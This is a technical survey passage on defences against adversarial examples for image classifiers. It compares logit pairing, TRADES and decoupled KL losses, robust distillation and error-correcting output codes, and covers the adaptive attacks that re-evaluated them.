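Loss(x, y) + λ·‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²

Here the network learns labels only from clean pictures, and attacked pictures affect training only through the pairing penalty. Training also used targeted attacks, which do not search for the worst perturbation the way standard adversarial training does. Targeted attacks make sense for testing on ImageNet, but a network trained only against them may remain vulnerable to other attacks.

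Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different, unreleased networks. They had also mainly recommended the loss with both cross-entropy terms. The 0.6% result therefore left open whether the published method had failed too.

### What pairing contributed on ImageNet

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained their own networks with logit pairing, using both clean and attacked images. With the original paper's settings, accuracy was 38.1% after ten steps of PGD and 2.1% after 2,000 steps, so the published method was about as weak as the released network.

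They then varied the training on a 152-layer network. The next table gives accuracy under 2,000 steps of targeted PGD at 16/255, after training with 10-step and 30-step attacks. Clean accuracy is for the network trained with 30-step attacks.

| Training pictures | Clean | 10-step training | 30-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked | 78.0% | 3.2% | 20.9% |
| Clean and attacked, with pairing | 73.5% | 3.3% | 23.0% |
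| Attacked only | 62.3% | 36.8% | 39.2% |

Pairing adds 0.1 or 2.1 points, while removing the clean pictures adds 18.3 points or more. Xie and Yuille traced most of this difference to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features using averages over a batch of pictures. Clean and attacked pictures have different averages, and mixing them harms robustness. When they kept the averages separate, mixed training reached 38.3%. Adding the pairing penalty to that network lowered the figure to 35.3%.

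The original baseline of 3.9% also looks far too low. Under only ten steps of PGD, Xie and Yuille's mixed training with a 10-step training attack scored 56.6%, and pairing reduced this to 47.3%. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, had already reached 49.7% under a ten-step attack by training a 101-layer network on attacked pictures without pairing. Their network and training set-up differed from those of Kannan and colleagues in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, but it suggests that much of the jump from 3.9% to 27.9% reflected a weak baseline.

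### Which variants kept some robustness

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested all three variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The first figure in each cell of the table is accuracy under a default PGD attack with one random start. The second is accuracy under a stronger attack with more and larger steps, which used 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the other two datasets. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two, and only the Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted.

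| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial pairing, labels on clean pictures only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Mixed adversarial training | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Mixed + adversarial pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
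| Attacked pictures only | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Attacked only + adversarial pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

Accuracy under attack collapsed on every dataset for clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, the two variants that need less computation. On MNIST, larger and more numerous attack steps cut the accuracy of clean logit pairing from 62.4% to 29.1%, and restarts caused the rest of the drop. The loss surface had many separate peaks, and for some images only a small share of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. SPSA, which only estimates gradients, missed this weakness. With a single start, it left accuracy at 44.8% for clean logit pairing and 54.1% for logit squeezing, presumably because it also got stuck on peaks that did not yield adversarial examples.

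Adversarial logit pairing kept some robustness, but the amount depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, it kept 10.7% accuracy under attack without any cross-entropy loss on attacked pictures, a few points more than adversarial training. The same method failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding pairing to mixed adversarial training raised accuracy under attack on Tiny ImageNet by 4.1 points. When the network trained only on attacked pictures, pairing raised it by just 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

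Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point. The small gains on MNIST could therefore be due to chance, but the gain of about three points on CIFAR-10 probably isn't. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even the surviving gains came from real robustness or from further distortion of the loss surface.

Their additional runs on Tiny ImageNet partly support the objection to targeted training. In mixed training, switching from targeted to untargeted training attacks raised accuracy under the strongest targeted attack from 9.4% to 17.9% without pairing, and from 13.5% to 20.1% with it. When training used only attacked pictures, the same switch lowered robust accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5%, and clean accuracy with untargeted training was only 19.6%.

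### Matching proportions instead of sizes

In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) later compared pairing with plain adversarial training on an 18-layer network, using the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, pairing raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 50.29% to 52.37%, but it made almost no difference under AutoAttack (46.13% against 46.33%) and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points.

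They argue that clean and attacked pictures follow different distributions, so a network should not have to give both the same logits. Their direct evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from a toy problem with two rings of points, in which pairing raised robustness while clean accuracy fell. But a drop in clean accuracy is plausible because the penalty treats both pictures alike, so a network can reduce it by pulling the clean logits towards the less certain attacked ones.

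Their replacement compares the relative sizes of the logits within each vector. They call it normalised mean square error, or NMSE:

(1 − p_y(x)) · ‖ f(x)/‖f(x)‖ − f(x̃)/‖f(x̃)‖ ‖²

Dividing each logit vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the squared distance between the two resulting vectors equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. For the cat's logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the attacked version's 3, 4 and 1, the squared distance is 0.144, and halving all the logits doesn't change it. The factor in front gives more weight to pictures whose clean version is hard for the network to classify.

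Removing the dependence on scale still leaves a shortcut. Adding 10 to all the logits does not change the decision, but it makes the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which reduces the distance from 0.144 to 0.009. Subtracting each vector's mean before dividing by its length would prevent this.

Liu and colleagues combine the term with parameter interpolation, which gives their method, PIAT, its name. After each pass through the training data, they replace the weights with a weighted average of the new weights and the previous average. The previous average's share is (n + 1)/(n + 10) after n passes, so it grows from 18% after the first pass to 93% after 120. This smooths the training and reduces the late decline in robust accuracy that often occurs in adversarial training.

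*PIAT* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports results for interpolation without NMSE, so comparing the two papers shows what each part contributes. The table gives results for the 18-layer network, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.28% | 46.33% | 58.48% | 23.85% |
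| + adversarial logit pairing | 79.74% | 46.13% | 57.29% | 23.57% |
| + NMSE | 84.77% | 46.60% | 58.88% | 24.82% |
| Interpolation only (2023) | 79.08% | 47.08% | 58.84% | 24.15% |
| Interpolation + NMSE (2023) | 80.76% | 48.80% | 54.34% | 25.79% |
| Interpolation + NMSE (2025) | 80.96% | 48.80% | 56.04% | 26.09% |

Without interpolation, NMSE avoids the loss of clean accuracy that pairing causes, which fits the diagnosis. But it improves robust accuracy over plain adversarial training by only 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100. With interpolation, He and colleagues found that the term improved robust accuracy more, by 1.72 and 1.64 points, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.5 points. Matching relative sizes therefore does not always preserve clean accuracy.

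Liu and colleagues also tested several terms with the same interpolation scheme on a wider network. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 48.35% with interpolation alone, 52.35% with the original pairing penalty added, and 53.83% with NMSE instead. TRADES, which compares probabilities instead of logits, reached 53.73%. On CIFAR-100, the results ranged only from 28.94% with pairing to 30.07% with NMSE. NMSE did better than the original penalty on both datasets, but its lead over TRADES was at most 0.82 points. Because neither paper reports an attack designed for the new term, such a small lead is weak evidence that NMSE is more robust than TRADES.

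*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) instead questions the target of the pairing, the clean logits, which may themselves depend on a photograph's background. If they do, pairing teaches the network to repeat that bias under attack. The method first corrects the clean logits for this influence, then pulls the attacked picture's probabilities towards the corrected ones.

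## Matching output distributions: TRADES, its successors and robust teachers

TRADES, the baseline in several of the tables above, also compares each picture with an attacked copy, but it uses the network's output probabilities instead of its logits. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived the method in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting a network's errors under attack into two kinds.

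### Two kinds of error

An attacker can succeed on a picture for either of two reasons. The network may misclassify the picture even without an attack, which counts as clean error. Or it may classify the picture correctly while a decision boundary runs within ε of it, which counts as boundary error. No picture belongs to both groups, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

RobustBench lists the main TRADES network with 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy, so its clean error is 15.08% and its boundary error is at least 31.84%.

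The two parts can conflict. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches between two classes every ε. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no clean error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can raise its error. Photographs need not behave like this, but the example shows that a designer may have to choose how much weight to give each part.

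Training cannot minimise a count of errors directly, because the count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. With two classes, let the sign of a single score f(x) decide the class, and let φ be a smooth or piecewise linear loss that falls as its argument grows and is at least 1 at zero. If a boundary lies within ε of x, some permitted x′ has a score of the opposite sign or zero. The product f(x)·f(x′) is then zero or negative, which makes φ at least 1. Averaging over all pictures gives

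boundary error ≤ average of [ max over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ) ]

for any positive constant λ. The right-hand side does not involve the true label. It measures only how far an attacker can move the output away from its clean value.

Zhang and colleagues add a similar bound for the clean error and prove that no better bound on the total could hold for every distribution of data. The bound may still be loose on a particular dataset. On handwritten 1s and 3s, it exceeded the measured error by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. The measured error was about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice that, though they call it tight. The theorems also cover only two classes, and Zhang and colleagues describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic.

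### The loss and one training step

For many classes, the usual form of the TRADES loss for one picture is

Loss(x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean picture. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i/q_i)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of output probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The weight β, which corresponds to 1/λ in the bound, is usually 6. The original paper used the cross-entropy between the two outputs for the second term. This differs from the KL divergence only by the entropy of p(x), which does not depend on x′, so the same x′ maximizes both.

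Take the cat with logits of 5, 3 and 1 and its attacked copy with 3, 4 and 1. The clean probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the attacked ones are 0.260, 0.705 and 0.035. The three classes contribute

1.045 − 0.210 − 0.013 = 0.822

to the divergence. With β = 6 the second term is 4.93, compared with 0.14 for the first.

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the divergence at 0.822, so TRADES avoids the shortcut in Liu and colleagues' normalised penalty. But halving all the logits cuts the divergence to 0.239 and raises the clean cross-entropy only from 0.14 to 0.41. The total loss drops from 5.08 to 1.84, even though the network still classifies the attacked copy as "dog". A network can therefore reduce the TRADES loss by becoming less confident as well as by becoming less sensitive.

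In each training step on CIFAR-10, the trainer first adds a tiny amount of random noise to each picture in a batch of 128. The noise is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when x′ = x, so its gradient there is zero too. The trainer then runs ten steps of PGD to increase the divergence, moving each pixel value by 0.007 at a time and keeping its total change within 0.031. Finally, the trainer updates the weights to reduce the sum of the two loss terms.

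The attack in standard adversarial training raises the loss on the true label, while the TRADES attack aims to change the output in any way. The second term of the TRADES loss needs no labels, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled pictures.

The weight β controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On an 18-layer network, raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 44.68% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. On MNIST, where the classes are easier to separate, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

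### How much of the claim survived

Zhang and colleagues reported that their wide 34-layer network had 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Their method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels.

Longer attacks hardly changed the accuracy, which was still 56.43% after 1,000 steps of PGD. The same kind of test had removed most of the robustness of logit pairing. On RobustBench, however, a network with the same clean accuracy scores 53.08%, which is 3.5 points below the original claim. The difference probably comes from the attack's loss function. In tests by Kanai and colleagues, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the targeted ratio loss lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer TRADES network by 2.7 points.

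A PGD result alone can therefore overstate the robustness of TRADES by several points. It can also overstate the robustness of other networks. The adversarially trained network in the same tests lost 2.5 points, and the network of Mądry and colleagues scores three points lower on RobustBench than Zhang and colleagues measured. TRADES led that network by 9.6 points under PGD and still leads it by 9.0 points on RobustBench.

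Much of TRADES's lead may come from a weak baseline, though. Robust accuracy often declines late in adversarial training, so keeping the final weights gives a worse network than stopping at the peak. The RobustBench entry for *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) is a PGD-trained network with early stopping and no term for matching outputs. Its robust accuracy is 53.42% and its clean accuracy is 85.34%, both slightly higher than those of TRADES.

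The early-stopped network is twice as wide as the TRADES network. Three other methods on the CIFAR-10 list appear with both widths, and their wider networks score 0.71 to 0.79 points higher. If early-stopped training gains about as much from the extra width, it would score around 52.7% at the TRADES network's width, 0.4 points below TRADES. This estimate is rough, and Kanai and colleagues found that TRADES had a larger advantage, 3.8 points, on their 18-layer network. Still, matching the outputs probably accounts for much less than nine points.

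### Taking the divergence apart

The KL divergence changes both the clean output and the attacked one, and it does so in different ways. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that its gradients are the same as those of a sum of two simpler losses. Writing z for the clean logits, z′ for the attacked ones, and p and q for the corresponding probabilities, the sum is

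¼ · Σ_j Σ_k p_j·p_k·[ (z_j − z_k) − (z′_j − z′_k) ]² − Σ_j p_j · log q_j

The first part is a weighted squared error that compares, for every pair of classes, the difference between their logits on the clean picture with the same difference on the attacked copy. The second part is a cross-entropy that uses the clean probabilities as soft labels for the attacked copy. The gradients match only if training treats the weights p_j·p_k, the attacked logits in the first part and the soft labels in the second as constants. The squared error therefore changes only the clean logits, and the cross-entropy changes only the attacked ones.

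For the cat picture, the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits goes from 2 to −1 under attack. That pair has a weight of 0.102 and accounts for 94% of the squared error, because the pairs involving "lorry" have weights of only 0.014 and 0.002. The cross-entropy part raises the "cat" logit and lowers the "dog" logit on the attacked copy, as intended. But the squared error lowers "cat" and raises "dog" on the clean picture, which is one way TRADES can lose clean accuracy.

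Cui and colleagues changed the squared error so that it also moves the attacked logits, and based its weights on the average probabilities for all pictures of the same true class. A photograph of a cat that the network mistakes for a dog then gets the weights of a typical cat. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also raises the weights to a power γ between 0 and 1, which makes them more even. With γ = 0.4, the cat–dog pair has about five times the weight of the dog–lorry pair, instead of 55 times.

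The table gives their results on CIFAR-100 with a wide 34-layer network. The baseline is an improved version of TRADES, which also perturbs the weights during training and raises the attack budget gradually.

| Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form with the same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| + squared error moves both sets of logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
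| + more even weights (γ = 0.4) | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| + weights from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |
| Equal weights for all pairs (γ = 0) | 67.99% | 30.98% |

The first two rows should agree, so the difference between them roughly shows the variation between runs. Letting the squared error move both sets of logits adds 0.22 points of robust accuracy, not much more than that variation. Most of the robustness gain, 1.28 points, comes from making the weights more even. Using class averages mainly improves clean accuracy.

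With equal weights, the squared error is proportional to the squared distance between the two logit vectors after subtracting each vector's mean. This is the pairing penalty from the previous section, except that adding a constant to every logit in a vector does not change it. Combined with the soft-label cross-entropy, it beats the KL divergence on both measures.

In their final loss, Cui and colleagues also weight the squared error four times as heavily, relative to the cross-entropy, as the KL divergence does. They chose the weights by trying several values, which slightly favours the new loss, but every setting they report has higher robust accuracy than the baseline.

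They attribute the improvement to larger gaps between classes. For almost every class, the gap between the average probability of the true class and that of its nearest rival is larger than with TRADES. But a network with better clean accuracy would tend to have larger gaps anyway, and the gap does not measure how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in the input.

### The closest comparisons on the leaderboard

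RobustBench also lists the new loss alongside an otherwise very similar method, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which uses the KL divergence. All four networks in the next table have the same wide 28-layer architecture. Both methods use 20 million synthetic training images for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
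| CIFAR-10, KL divergence | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10, Decoupled KL | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-100, KL divergence | 72.58% | 38.83% |
| CIFAR-100, Decoupled KL | 73.85% | 39.18% |

Cui and colleagues say they started from the earlier method's published code and changed only the loss. This makes the comparisons unusually well controlled, but the gains are only 0.42 and 0.35 percentage points. Each accuracy is measured on 10,000 test images and has a standard error of nearly half a point. Testing both networks on the same images makes the difference between them less uncertain than it would be with two independent tests, but chance could still explain either gain on its own.

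The entries have also been tested differently. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a further attack that lowers the KL network's accuracy to 38.77%, but no such attack for the Decoupled KL network. Still, the improvement seems to repeat, since the 2025 paper reports averages over three runs of 67.75% on CIFAR-10 and 39.37% on CIFAR-100. It is much smaller than the 1.62-point improvement in the CIFAR-100 experiments without synthetic images, perhaps because more training data leaves less for a better loss to improve.

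Cui and colleagues call their results state of the art, and on these lists that is true among single networks of this size. Larger networks and combinations of networks score higher, so the Decoupled KL entries rank ninth on CIFAR-10 and fourth on CIFAR-100.

Later papers combine similar terms in new ways. *D2R* (2025) uses both KL divergence and squared error to train a network alongside a second one that guides it. *RegMix* (2025) replaces a squared-distance penalty with two unequally weighted KL terms, one in each direction. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* describes a fine-tuning procedure that uses the 2024 loss. Ten attack steps maximise the loss, and training then minimises it on the resulting images.

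### Learning from a robust teacher

The soft labels in TRADES come from the same network's output on the clean picture. They can also come from a different network. In knowledge distillation, a trained teacher network supplies soft labels for a student, usually to make a small network more accurate. *LTD* (2021), which applies distillation to adversarial training, gives the standard loss as

Loss(x, y) + λ · KL( p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x) )

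where both sets of probabilities in the second term use the same temperature T. The gradient of that term shrinks in proportion to 1/T², so λ = T² keeps the two terms in balance.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) showed that the KL term pushes the student towards matching logits as the temperature T rises, and towards matching labels as T approaches zero (*Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*). In their experiments, students trained to match the teacher's logits directly had higher ordinary accuracy than students trained with the KL term.

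Defensive distillation used the same method, but its teacher was an ordinary network with no robustness to pass on. But in 2020 Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues found that a student can acquire most of an adversarially trained teacher's robustness from clean pictures alone, according to Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues. If so, the teacher's outputs on clean pictures must contain information about how to resist attacks.

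### What the teacher's logits contain

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, looked for that information, hoping to find a property of robust logits that ordinary training could imitate without much computation. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without adversarial training, using three random starts for each experiment. Their distillation experiments used CIFAR-10, with the same architecture for teacher and student. They trained the student only on clean images, to minimise the sum of absolute differences between its logits and the teacher's.

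To measure robustness, they ran the first two attacks in AutoAttack. They used Auto-PGD with cross-entropy first, then Auto-PGD with the ratio loss on the pictures the network still classified correctly. For a few networks, they checked that the full AutoAttack and one further attack gave similar results. The teacher had 74.0% clean accuracy and 41.5% accuracy under attack. The student had 75.2% and 30.4%, so it kept nearly three quarters of the teacher's robustness without training on any attacked pictures.

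They identified three characteristics of the robust networks' logits:

- Both the largest logit and its lead over the second largest are smaller on average than in ordinary networks. Most pictures have small leads and a few have large ones.
- Robust networks are confident about different pictures, especially objects on plain backgrounds. When Seguin and colleagues ranked the pictures in each class by confidence, 11.8% had very different ranks in a robust and an ordinary network. Between two robust networks the share was about 1.1%.
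- The logits of the wrong classes carry information that a student needs in order to become robust.

The first characteristic, a smaller lead, is compatible with robustness because robustness depends on the size of the lead (the margin) relative to how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in the input. An ordinary network has large leads on nearly every picture but no robustness, because its outputs are too sensitive. Within a robust network, pictures with large leads are much more likely to survive an attack.

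Evidence for the third characteristic comes from altering the teacher's logits before training the student on them. Seguin and colleagues kept the k largest logits for each image and shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. When they kept the top three, the student had almost 80% of the robustness of a student trained on unaltered targets. It came within 1% only when they kept the top seven of the ten. The next table gives the results of more drastic alterations.

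| Targets for the student | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits, unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest logit kept, others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Teacher's values in an ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.00% |

The second student apparently learned only the teacher's answer and its confidence, yet it kept 13.3% accuracy under attack. For the third student, Seguin and colleagues corrected the teacher's outputs on the 19.6% of training pictures it misclassifies, swapping the logit of the predicted class with that of the true class. Nearly all the remaining robustness disappeared, so it had come from the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher labels a cat as a dog, its output carries the information that this particular cat resembles a dog, and correcting the mistake removes that information.

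The third student's targets are much like smoothed labels, with the amount of smoothing varying from picture to picture. Their failure is consistent with the earlier results on label smoothing.

For each picture, the fourth student's targets take their ten values from the robust network and the order of the classes from an ordinary network. Seguin and colleagues concluded that simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to make a network robust, because the useful information is specific to each picture and spread over most of the classes.

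### Whether the outputs cause the robustness

The experiment does show a causal effect of the targets on the student. Changing only the targets, with the same architecture, pictures and loss, cut accuracy under attack from 30.4% to zero. The targets also affected the student's internal representations. In students that failed to become robust, the representations of slightly perturbed copies of a picture began to spread apart in the early layers, as in an ordinary network.

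But the fourth student is strong evidence against the idea that a favourable geometry is enough. For every training picture, its targets contain the same ten values as the robust teacher's, but assigned to different classes. This leaves the length of the logit vector, the gap between the two largest logits and the entropy of the probabilities unchanged. A penalty on any of these quantities would be the same for both sets of targets, yet the student trained on the teacher's original targets is partly robust and the fourth student is not robust at all.

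It is less clear which part of the class order matters. An ordinary network gets almost all its training pictures right, so using its order also corrects the robust teacher's mistakes. The effect could come from those corrections or from the order of the other classes. A student trained with only the mistakes corrected and all the other logits left in place would help to separate the two explanations, but none of the four students in the table was trained this way.

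The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the student imitates the teacher. The teacher supplies ten logits for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and adversarial training has already made the function that produces them insensitive to small changes. A student that reproduces those logits may end up with a similar function. Seguin and colleagues found that pictures with similar logits in a robust network also look alike in colour and shape, while in an ordinary network they mostly share only a class. The logits therefore seem to record which pictures the robust network treats as similar. Nobody has shown how to obtain this information without first training a robust network.

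A network can be robust without keeping this structure on its training pictures. Teachers that trained for more than about 100 passes through the data remained robust but could no longer pass their robustness on to a student. By then they had overfitted, and their logits on the training pictures had large leads like those of an ordinary network, although the leads on test pictures stayed small. The student sees only the training pictures, and the teacher's logits on those no longer contained the information it needed.

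Distillation on clean pictures alone also doesn't pass on all of the teacher's robustness. The student was 11 points less robust than its teacher, even when it learned from the teacher's best stage for distillation. In the earlier work by Goldblum and colleagues, students matched or exceeded their teachers' robustness only when distillation also included attacked pictures.

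## Replacing one score per class with an error-correcting code

The methods so far keep one logit per class and change how the network learns it. An output code replaces those logits with codewords, strings of bits that are each +1 or −1. The designer assigns a codeword to each class, the network predicts the bits, and the class with the nearest codeword is the prediction. Dietterich and Bakiri introduced the idea in 1991 for ordinary classification. They took it from communications, where extra bits let a receiver recover a message after noise has corrupted part of it.

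Each bit splits the classes into two groups. One bit might separate cats, ships and frogs from the other seven classes of CIFAR-10, and another might separate cats, lorries and horses from the rest. *Classic machine learning methods* (2023), a textbook account, reports an argument that random splits usually work about as well as carefully designed ones.

### A sixteen-bit code

The number of positions in which two codewords differ is their Hamming distance. A Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions, gives well-separated codewords. The usual way to build one starts from a single +1 and repeatedly doubles the table:

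H(2n) = [ H(n), H(n) ; H(n), −H(n) ]

Four doublings give sixteen rows of sixteen bits, any two of them at distance 8. Two of the rows could serve as codewords for "cat" and "dog":

cat: + − + − + − + − + − + − + − + −

dog: + + − − + + − − + + − − + + − −

If three bits of the prediction for a cat image are wrong, the prediction is at distance 3 from "cat" and at least 5 from every other codeword, so the network still classifies the image as "cat". In general, a code with minimum distance d corrects up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits, which is three for d = 8. Four errors can produce a tie. Five errors among the eight bits that separate "cat" from "dog" leave the prediction at distance 5 from "cat" and 3 from "dog", so the network classifies the image as "dog".

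A code with ten codewords of sixteen bits has a minimum distance of at most 8. The usual method of one score per class is also a code, whose codewords each have a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. Its minimum distance is 2, so it corrects no errors.

### Why the bits must fail separately

The code seems to force an attacker to corrupt at least four bits at once. How hard that is depends on whether the bits tend to fail together. If each of the sixteen bits is wrong on 5% of pictures and the errors are independent, four or more bits are wrong on only 0.7% of pictures. If all the bits fail on the same pictures, the figure is 5%, the same as for a single bit, so the code provides no benefit.

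Even if the bits' errors were independent on ordinary photographs, an attacker could choose a perturbation that makes them coincide. Suppose the outputs respond linearly to the picture and flipping any one bit takes a perturbation of Euclidean length r. If the same direction in pixel space pushes five bits towards error, a perturbation of length r flips all five. If the five directions are at right angles, the attacker needs a length of √5·r, about 2.2 times as much, so even very different bits add less protection than the number of errors suggests.

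### The 2019 defence

Verma and Swami proposed Hadamard codes as a defence in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (NeurIPS 2019). Errors in different bits are often correlated, which reduces the effective distance between codewords, so they divided the bits among four networks with no shared weights. With a 16-bit code, each network predicts four bits. They expected the different tasks and separate weights to make the errors sufficiently independent. In a footnote, they conceded that coding theory assumes random noise, while adversarial perturbations are not random.

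The decoder passes each raw bit output z_j through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. It then compares the results with the codeword C_k of each class k:

s_k = Σ_j C_kj · tanh(z_j)

p_k = max(s_k, 0) / Σ_i max(s_i, 0)

This rule does not count wrong bits, so the guarantee of correcting three of them can fail. Suppose that three of the eight bits separating "cat" from "dog" are completely wrong, at −1 relative to the cat's codeword, and the other five are correct but only at 0.5. The cat's score minus the dog's is 2·(5 × 0.5 − 3) = −1, so "dog" scores higher than "cat" although only three bits are wrong. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) also observes that this defence does not actively use error correction when it classifies. It proposes adding error correction and allowing the classifier to give no answer.

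Verma and Swami argued that an attacker must move the outputs further to get from one codeword to another, and so must change the picture more. They acknowledged that this assumes similar sensitivity to the input, the condition from the opening section, which they said they had observed on several datasets. They also argued that their decoder gives uncertain probabilities over a larger region than softmax does, making confident mistakes harder to produce.

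The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under PGD. Only the last network used adversarial training.

| Network | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary logits | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| One network, 16-bit code | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| Two networks, one score per class | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| Four networks, 16-bit code | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| Four networks, 32-bit code | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Four networks, 64-bit code | 89.6% | 60.1% |
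| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The code by itself adds only 2.9 points. Almost all the apparent robustness comes when the code is combined with separate networks, as expected if the bits need to be independent. The 32-bit defence also seemed to beat adversarial training by ten points, while using a small fraction of the weights and no attacks during training.

### How the attack had failed

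Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated this defence and twelve others in 2020. They became suspicious because a plot of accuracy against the attack budget still showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same uniform grey. The classifier gives the grey picture only one label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. Verma and Swami had read the same plot as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

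The cause was in the code that combined the networks, which applied an S-shaped function to each bit output, took a logarithm and passed the result to softmax. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. This chain is numerically very unstable, which is probably why the gradients were useless to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues removed the S-shaped function and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between class scores. This lowered accuracy below 20% at a budget of 0.031.

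They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted a success at any step, not only the last. Accuracy fell to under 5%, from the claimed 57%.

The unstable arithmetic probably explains only part of the misleading result. The single network with a 16-bit code used the same kind of decoder, yet the original PGD reduced its accuracy to 9.9%. Separating the networks must also have made the search harder, but the adaptive attack overcame most of that difficulty.

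### A targeted challenge

*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that tries to force a particular wrong class, chosen at random. This is harder than causing any mistake, which was all Tramèr and colleagues needed to do. The version of the defence used by Zhang, Tondi and colleagues has a separate branch for every bit, after six shared layers. The attack works directly on the raw bit outputs. At each step it changes the input to move the bit furthest from its value in the target codeword towards that value, while keeping the perturbation small.

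An attack on 300 test pictures from each of three datasets forced the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, 93.3% of the traffic signs and 72.3% of the MNIST digits. The traffic-sign network had 32 classes and 32-bit codewords. An older attack, adapted to the decoder, succeeded on only 42.3% of the signs. Testing with that attack alone would have made the longer code look much safer.

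The attacks had no fixed budget, so these figures do not convert into robust accuracy at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion corresponds to a perturbation about 20% larger than the one that fooled an ordinary network with the same basic design. The differences are about 50% for traffic signs and 40% for digits, though the attack succeeded on different shares of the pictures. The code may therefore have made attacks somewhat harder, but Zhang and colleagues called the security gain minor.

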